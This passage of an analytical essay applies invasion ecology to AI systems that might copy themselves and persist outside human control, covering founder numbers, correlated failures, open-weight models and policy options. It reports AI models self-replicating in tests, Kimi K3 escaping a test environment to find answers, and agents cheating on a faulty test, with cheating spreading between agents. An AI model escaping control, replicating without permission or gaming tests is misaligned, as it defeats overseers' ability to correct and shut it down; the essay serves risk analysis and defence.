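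For birds, the number of releases may be linked to harm indirectly, through range size. Evans and colleagues classified the effects of 113 introduced species, of which 37 had at least reduced the population of a native species. Birds with larger introduced ranges and broader habitat use tended to have more severe effects. If more releases lead to larger ranges, and larger ranges to more harm, then more releases should also lead to more harm, but the study did not test this. The link could also be weak. If the correlations between releases and range and between range and harm were both 0.4, a link through range alone would give a correlation of only 0.16 between releases and harm.

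Part of the link between range and harm may also come from uneven research. Evans and colleagues note that biologists are more likely to notice and study widespread birds. Only 119 of the 415 species with introduced populations had any data on their effects.

Traits of the species and the place also predict harm. Kumschick and colleagues left range out of their measure of impact and found that large birds and mammals that use many habitats did the most damage in Europe. According to *What factors increase the vulnerability of native birds*, native birds are more vulnerable on islands, in warm regions, and when they are smaller than the invader.

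### Arrivals and severity in forests

Delavaux, Crowther and colleagues (2023), in *Native diversity buffers against severity of non-native tree invasions*, tested the early and later stages of invasion separately. They used forest surveys from around the world, with distance from a shipping port as a proxy for propagule pressure. Among more than 17,000 sampled plots, those closer to ports were more likely to contain at least one foreign tree species.

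Among the roughly 3,500 plots that contained foreign trees, distance from a port no longer predicted how severe the invasion was, measured as the foreign share of either tree species or basal area (the combined cross-section of the trunks). Forests with more diverse native trees had less severe invasions.

The contrast supports the idea that arrivals matter most at the start, but plots near ports may have been exposed to foreign trees for longer and been disturbed more, so the first result may not be due to arrivals alone. The second analysis had far fewer plots, which makes a modest effect easier to miss. Neither measure of severity includes damage to native species.

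Part of the apparent benefit of native diversity also comes from how the foreign share of species is calculated. One foreign species makes up half the species in a plot with one native species, but only a tenth in a plot with nine. The models explained nearly 70% of the variation in this share. They explained only 7% to 14% for basal area, which avoids most of the calculation problem and reflects how thoroughly foreign trees take over a forest.

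The analysis of historic American plant sales described earlier similarly found that sales explained which ornamental species established, but not which became invasive. Once a garden plant grows wild across a state, the wild plants probably produce far more seeds than escape from newly planted gardens.

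## Whether identical AI copies count as separate founders

Propagule pressure might also matter for AI systems if they could copy themselves and keep running without human permission. People might shut down a single copy before it made another but miss a few out of a thousand, so the number of copies at the start could determine whether a population persists. In tests, some AI models have copied themselves to other machines without human help. However, a security expert quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* says the results might look far less alarming on a real network with even moderate monitoring.

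The comparison with introduced species depends on whether copies of an AI model succeed or fail independently. A hundred starlings differ in age, health and genes, but a hundred copies may be exactly alike, in which case one security patch or detection method could stop them all.

### What would count as a founder

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) defines a population of AI systems by its active members, called units. Each unit has a model, tools, memory and a computing budget, and can help add more units. A stored file of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) does not count until it is part of a running system, just as a seed in a packet is not yet a founder. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one unit if they act as one system, so a thousand running processes could be a single founder.

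On this definition, a release would be a group of active copies that start running outside human control at about the same time. The population would be established once it could sustain itself without further releases, with new copies replacing those that ran out of computing time, lost access to a machine or were removed by defenders.

In Crawley and Tanaka's model, each copy has a probability q of adding to the population in each period, each success adds κ copies on average, and a fraction μ of the existing copies disappears. If the copies work independently, the population grows on average only if κq is greater than μ. Suppose q is 10%, κ is 1.5 and μ is 20%. A hundred copies would then gain 15 and lose 20 in an average period, and a million would shrink at the same rate. The model tracks only the average, so it leaves out the chance losses that could wipe out a few copies even when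 κq exceeds μ.

### How shared weaknesses change the curve

If each copy has a 1% chance of founding a lasting population and the copies succeed or fail independently, at least one of 100 copies will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 almost always will.

Correlation measures how closely the outcomes of copies in a release are linked. At 0 the copies are independent, and at 1 they all succeed or all fail, so a thousand copies have no better chance than one. For values in between, the beta formula that Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues used for bird releases also applies, with the chance per copy depending on something all the copies in a release share, such as whether defenders already know the model's weaknesses. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses the same formula for repeated attempts by a language model (an AI system that generates text) at a single problem, and gives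 the correlation between two attempts as 1/(α + β + 1). If the average chance, α/(α + β), is 1%, a correlation of 0.1 requires α = 0.09 and β = 8.91. The table shows the chance that at least one copy succeeds at four levels of correlation.

| Copies | Correlation 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 21% | 5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 91% | 35% | 7% |

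At a correlation of 0.1, about 600,000 copies would be needed to match the 63% chance of success that 100 independent copies have. In more than half of all releases, each copy has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so even a thousand will probably fail. In about 3% of releases, each copy has a better than 10% chance, so a hundred are more than enough. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that, for large N, the chance of complete failure under a beta distribution shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). With α at 0.09, ten times as many copies reduce that chance by only about 19%.

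Correlation concentrates successes in fewer releases, much as superspreading concentrates infections in fewer outbreaks, but the average remains one success per 100 copies in every column. When at least one copy in a release of 100 succeeds, the average number of successes is 1.6 if the copies are independent and 4.9 if the correlation is 0.1.

The 1% average and 0.1 correlation are only illustrations, and even exact values would not determine a release's chance of success. Suppose a patch blocks every copy in 91% of releases, and each copy has an 11% chance in the other 9%. The average is still 1% and the correlation is still 0.1, but a release can succeed at most about 9% of the time, however many copies it contains. Shared disasters limit a single large release of beetles in the same way.

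### How alike the failures might be

Clonal organisms give some idea of how identical AI copies might fare. Gertzen and colleagues' water fleas, mostly close relatives, seemed to do well or badly together within each enclosure. But several species of asexual wasp have established from stocks descended from one or two females, so near-identical founders can succeed if their shared traits suit the place.

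Research on language models has measured shared failures more directly, though mostly in exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

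Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had decided independently. In the beta formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Some of those applicants may have been less qualified, so the models were not necessarily making a shared mistake. This distinction would not matter for AI copies, because the curve is equally flat whether they share a flaw or face defences that would stop any system.

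Many of these studies test whether a group of models gives better answers than one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with about 91% for the best single model. But a population needs only one success, so how often all 15 models failed is more relevant. They all failed on 1.6% of questions, while the best model alone failed on 9.5%. The extra models helped, though far less than independent ones would have. If the other 14 had each failed independently on half the questions, all 15 would have failed on fewer than one question in 100,000.

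Copies of one model should be more alike than these different models are. But two systems that make the same mistake about Colombian law may not be vulnerable to the same patch, so none of these figures can simply replace the 0.1 in the example.

### What could make copies more or less alike

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that the number of models in a group is a poor measure of how independent they are. They recommend comparing whole systems, including their instructions, memories and tools. The idea comes partly from ecology, where several species that do the same job protect an ecosystem only if they respond differently to a disturbance.

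One study compared text from 38 models, measuring similarity by how much a compression program could shorten one model's text with the help of another's. After adjustment for the mix of characters in the text, the least similar pairs had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers showed no such pattern, so copies that appear to behave differently might still fail together. The models had no tools or memories in these tests, so it is unclear how much those would help.

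Copies of one model could still differ in where they run and what they do. If they ran on several companies' machines, no single company could remove them all. Copies with different tasks would meet different obstacles, and different instructions or memories might lead them to respond differently to the same obstacle. But they would share any flaw in the weights, and a common account, controller or software update could cause them all to fail at once.

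Communication can also make copies more alike. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) programming problems with one faulty test. The agents could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. When they could see that a teammate's cheat had passed as acceptable work, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

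Agents with identical weights can therefore act almost independently in one setting and almost in unison in another. Memory also affected how often agents cheated. On a second problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with no record of teammates' work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, close to that baseline.

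Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid studied cheating on code, which is very different from survival outside human control, but the same channels could spread a mistake that exposes every copy or a discovery that helps them all.

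### Where the comparison with organisms fails

Like viruses, AI copies need no mates, but cooperation could still create an Allee effect. In Crawley and Tanaka's second model, the copies pool their work on one attempt to expand, and a success lets every member add κ copies on average. Larger groups succeed more often, so the population tends to grow only above a critical size:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

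Here p_ref is the success rate of a group of size N_ref, and β, which is unrelated to the β in the beta distribution, measures how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. In the example, a group of 16 copies succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses. With β at 0.035, the critical size is about 463. The critical size is very sensitive to the loss rate. If copies disappeared 1.5 times as fast, the group would need a 30% success rate, and the critical size would be about 21,000.

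The threshold depends on the assumption that one success helps every member. If a success instead added a fixed number of copies, a larger group in this example would gain fewer copies per member, and growing past 463 would not help. Crawley and Tanaka call the model a toy theory and do not claim that current systems are near a threshold. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem but has published results on security tasks only for teams of up to 16. They recommend increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled settings and estimating the threshold again for each new generation of models.

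Extinction would also be less final. When the last introduced bird dies, the population is gone, but someone could restart an AI population from a saved copy years later, so a count of zero active copies would not prove that the danger was over. The spiny water flea's winter eggs are the closest parallel among the animals described earlier. If a person has to restart the copies, however, the restart is a new release and the old population did not establish.

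Defenders also adapt, and a larger release of AI copies gives them more chances to notice one and stop the rest. More founders can harm an introduced species through crowding, but they do not make a frost harsher, and they do not usually help the species' enemies learn to kill it. Suppose each AI copy has a 1% chance of founding a population and, independently, a 2% chance of alerting defenders in time to stop the whole release. Ten copies would then succeed about 8% of the time and 40 copies about 15%, but 100 copies only about 8% and 1,000 almost never.

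### The debate over evolvable AI

Copies might not stay identical. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Such evolution requires copies that differ, pass on their differences and multiply at different rates. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which human control erodes and the systems that copy themselves best become more common. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, as experiments with very simple digital organisms have done.

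If all copies of an AI are identical, a patch that works on one works on all of them, and none survive to evolve resistance. Variation among the copies would weaken this protection. If one copy in 1,000 has an inherited difference that resists the patch, a release of 100 has about a 10% chance of including such a copy, and a release of 1,000 has a 63% chance. The survivors would pass their resistance to their descendants. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* compares this process to antibiotic resistance. It warns that imperfect control over reproduction favours traits that help AI systems escape that control, so people must keep complete control over how these systems reproduce.

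The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that today's AI is domesticated, not feral, because companies and customers decide which systems survive and mostly prefer obedient and helpful ones. Some people may select systems for harmful purposes, but Boudry regards that as breeding by bad actors rather than natural selection. Müller and colleagues object that farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect human control, such as milk or fur, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could undermine human control. Boudry answers that chess programs now far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control. That example offers limited reassurance about systems that can act outside a game.

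The two sides disagree less about whether self-replicating AI could establish itself than about how much harm it would do. Boudry thinks it plausible that such AI will one day run wild, through accident or malice, and be very hard to eliminate completely. But he expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. That history is useful evidence that self-replicating software can persist while doing limited damage, but weaker evidence about systems that could redesign their own copies, since people still write most malware.

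The exchange continued in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) accept that the self-copying seen so far did not result from evolution, but say it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. They also argue that testers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which may not reveal rare catastrophic failures. They add that regulators should not wait for certainty when society could collapse. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have nearly always judged animals by their outward traits, and that the precautionary principle tends to leave out the benefits lost through a ban. He still supports their proposal to ban releasing self-replicating AI agents.

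Regulators would need a way to recognise a system that could start such a population. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking whether a system can start new copies by itself, whether the copies inherit its instructions, memories or code, whether these can change, whether some versions are favoured over others, and whether the system has access to outside resources. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, propose assessing AI risk with indicators from theoretical ecology, and derive three as examples from models of populations and ecosystems. Ecologists developed such models for organisms, so indicators based on them may need adjusting for saved copies and for defenders who learn.

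## Open-weight AI models as a supply of founders

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet, so they can cut off a customer who misuses a model. Other developers publish their weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights that anyone can download and run. A full open-source release also includes the training data and code.

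A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that once the files have spread, the developer is less able to control who uses them, watch for misuse or improve the safeguards. People can also alter the model. After the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, their chairmen warned in a November report that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. For example, IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

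### Seeds, garden plants and escapes

Each open-weight model is like an introduced species, so the number of models resembles colonization pressure. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, all released in late 2026, raised that number by three, regardless of how many people downloaded them. Propagule pressure corresponds to the number of copies of one model that run autonomously outside human control.

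A downloaded model is inactive until someone runs it, like a seed in a packet. Most running copies are like garden plants or pets, because each has an owner who pays for the machine and can shut the copy down.

Estimating the number of founders therefore takes several steps, as it does for ships and pet shops. Researchers would need to know how many people download a model, how many copies they run, how many of those copies can act on their own, and how many end up with nobody in control. There are figures for the first two steps but hardly any for the last.

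### Downloads and modified versions

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models, mostly on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Total downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. The Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba accounted for 942 million of these, and Meta's Llama models for 476 million.

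These totals count every request for a model's files, so automated tests that fetch the same model every night inflate them. They also miss copies made after a download, since a company can download a model once and run it on thousands of machines. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records, which exclude duplicate downloads but still miss these later copies.

The number of modified versions is also growing. By February 2026, 69% of new adaptations of the models that Lambert and Brand tracked were based on Qwen models, up from 1% two years earlier. *80% of US AI Startups Now Use Chinese Open-Source Models, Congress Warned*, a news summary of a report by a US congressional commission, cites over 100,000 models derived from Qwen. It is unclear how many of these should count as separate species. Some may differ from the original only in tone, while others may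 lack its safeguards.

The download total is a poor measure of how many copies could survive on their own, because it counts every model equally, however capable it is. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which are generally less capable than the largest ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Ergo was 177 days behind.

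### Copies that are running

Many people who download a model never put it to regular use. In a survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often.

The companies in the House investigation make heavy use of open models. According to IANS, Airbnb's customised Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and the delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid the models' developers, so sales figures would not have included any of this use. But these copies run inside company systems, and DoorDash said it could replace most of its models almost immediately.

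The nearest thing to a field count comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*. Ollama is a free program for running open models, and it does not ask for a password by default. Every day for a year, the team scanned the internet for Ollama servers that anyone could reach. They found 10,473 on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last. The number of distinct model names on these servers rose from 1,797 to 5,643, so the variety of models grew much faster than the number of servers. (This overstates the variety somewhat, because different sizes of one model have different names.)

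The scans found servers at 152,137 different addresses over the year. The median address appeared on five days, while 26% appeared on only one day and 10% on 90 days or more. A server that changes its address looks like one server shutting down and another starting, so the true lifetimes are probably longer.

On average, 775 addresses appeared each day and 761 disappeared. A population can therefore stay about the same size while depending entirely on new arrivals. If people had stopped setting up servers, the total would have fallen by about 6% on the first day. Nothing in the data suggests that the remaining servers would have created replacements, so this population is not established by the ecological definition.

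The count is also a poor estimate of propagule pressure. It leaves out servers that are behind a firewall or use other programs, and it records which models are installed but not whether they act autonomously. The most common model, a version of SmolLM2 that takes up only 271 megabytes, probably could not rent a machine or evade a security team.

### The argument that wide release raises the risk

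An open model may have thousands of operators, and a few of them will give it a payment account, broad permissions and very little supervision. Suppose a million copies of a model are running, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of escaping its owner's control, and each escaped copy has a 1% chance of founding a lasting population. About ten copies would escape each year, and the chance that at least one of them founds a lasting population would be about 10%. With ten million copies, that chance would be about 63%. The increase would be smaller if the copies shared weaknesses.

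Open weights may also raise each copy's chance of success. A developer can cut off an agent that depends on a closed model, but not an escaped agent with its own copy of the weights. Modified copies may also lack safeguards. According to the House report, people can strip the safeguards from the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also cites an American developer's finding that the model can build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as a closed model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

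There is some evidence that open models can get past the limits people set for them. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the earlier Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment in August to look up test answers online. This is far short of earning money and replacing lost copies for months.

### Replies to the argument

Running a capable model takes expensive hardware. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up about 1.5 terabytes, over 5,000 times as much as the small SmolLM2 model. Copying it over a fast connection of one gigabit per second would take more than three hours, and the new copy would then need a group of expensive, idle processors. In Mozilla's survey, 27% of developers named computing costs as a major challenge and 23% named hosting difficulty, even though these developers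 had budgets and legal identities.

The hardware barrier still exists, but it is getting lower. Mozilla reports that, on a general index of ability, the best model that can run on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that can run on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below it. As small models improve, escaped copies will need less hardware to do the same things. Some might not have to pay for hardware, because strangers can install and run models on a server that has no password.

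Another reply is that most copies have operators who want them to do a particular job. An Airbnb assistant that began renting servers would be a fault for Airbnb to fix. Even harmful copies usually have someone directing them. The House report describes break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That is a serious harm of open release, but it does not require a self-sustaining population. Still, if there are millions of copies, it is only partly reassuring that most have careful owners, because a population could start from a single copy without one.

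Open models also help the people who would have to respond to an escape. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Researchers who have a model's weights can also study and alter it directly. If defenders used open models to close the security holes that an escaped copy would need, a wide release could lower each copy's chance of survival. Nobody has measured whether this benefit outweighs the help the same models give to attackers.

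Closed models can also run in vast numbers. An escaped agent could copy its instructions and memory, which may be small text files, to a new machine and keep using a closed model through a paid account, without needing to copy the weights. The developer could block the account, but it would first have to identify the agent among its customers.

Many copies of open models are also easy to cut off, because they run on the machines of a few hosting companies. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one of these companies, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI handled for outside developers at the end of March. Whether someone can switch off a copy may therefore matter more than whether its weights are public.

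### Changing what developers release

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. In ecological terms, the removal lowers each founder's chance of success but doesn't change the number of founders.

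The reduction is small next to the improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, which solved only 33%. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so anyone who wanted a model better at hacking could choose that one. When many models are available, the most dangerous one matters more than the average, and one developer's caution does little to change how dangerous that one is. Hacking skill is also only part of what a copy would need, because it might survive by doing ordinary paid work.

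### Limiting supply or making unattended operation harder

Governments could instead limit the number of copies by restricting which weights developers may publish or who may have them. In *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone propose something similar for abandoned robots, based on Florida's exotic animal laws. They suggest licences for producing, importing and possessing high-risk machines, along with tags, kill switches and bounties for removing strays.

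Florida's experience with Burmese pythons suggests that late limits on supply don't work well. Stone and Stone quote a review which concluded that the population most likely began with a fairly small number of pet snakes released before 1985. Licensing has not removed their descendants. It would be even less effective against model weights that thousands of people already have, because a python breeder needs space and food for every snake, while copying a file costs almost nothing. A limit on supply can therefore affect future models much more than existing ones.

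The House chairmen's proposals would not necessarily reduce the number of copies. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but they also want the United States to build its own open-weight models. Their main concerns are security and dependence on China, not escaped copies. Their proposed "AI bill of materials" could still help with escapes, because it would list the models inside a product and give researchers better records of where each model is running.

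The alternative is to make it harder for a copy to run without an owner. Cloud companies could check who rents their machines and shut down any that nobody takes responsibility for, banks could look for accounts that no person controls, and programs such as Ollama could require a password by default. These measures would also work against models that are already public.

Which approach works better depends on how fast escaped copies could replace themselves. Suppose each makes 1.2 new copies on average before someone removes it. In the simplest birth-death model, a single escaped copy then has a 17% chance of founding a lasting population. If 100 copies escape, at least one is almost certain to succeed, and if defenders cut the number of escapes to ten, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 84%. If they instead reduce the average from 1.2 to 0.9, every population eventually dies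 out, however many copies escape.

That example favours the defenders because 1.2 is close to 1. If each copy made three new ones, the same proportional cut would leave 2.25, and a single escape would still have a 56% chance of establishing itself. If each escape is very unlikely to succeed, halving the number of escapes halves the risk. Limits on supply are most useful in that case, but they also take the models away from everyone who would have used them harmlessly.

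Measures against unattended operation depend on cooperation from hosting providers and server owners. The ten largest hosting providers accounted for 47% of the servers that Xu and colleagues observed, weighted by how long each server lasted. These companies could therefore act on almost half of the servers, but escaped copies might collect on the rest. Owners cannot be relied on to help, since for each of five security flaws, fewer than 3% of the addresses running a vulnerable version of Ollama had been patched by the end of the study.

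### Evidence that could decide between them

If establishment depends mainly on supply, models with more running copies should produce more lasting escapes than equally capable models with fewer. To test this, researchers would have to count only the copies that survive without an owner, since a popular model will produce more short-lived escapes even if none could last.

If conditions matter more, the survival of stray copies should change when a hosting company changes its rules. For example, if one provider started closing machines with no identifiable customer and a similar provider did not, researchers could compare how long stray copies last on each. They could also check whether copies that disappear from the first provider turn up elsewhere.

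Experiments in sealed networks could vary both the number of copies and the difficulty of obtaining machines, as the fruit fly experiment varied founder numbers and temperature. Researchers would start with one, ten or 100 copies, make machines easy or hard to obtain, and add no copies after the first day. If populations in the hard setting died out at every starting number, that would favour making unattended operation harder. If populations that started with 100 copies often survived there while those that started with ten did not, limiting the number of copies would also help.

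All of this requires records of failures, as it does with introduced species. A company that finds and deletes a stray agent on its servers has little reason to tell anyone, so the public may hear only about the rare copies that last.
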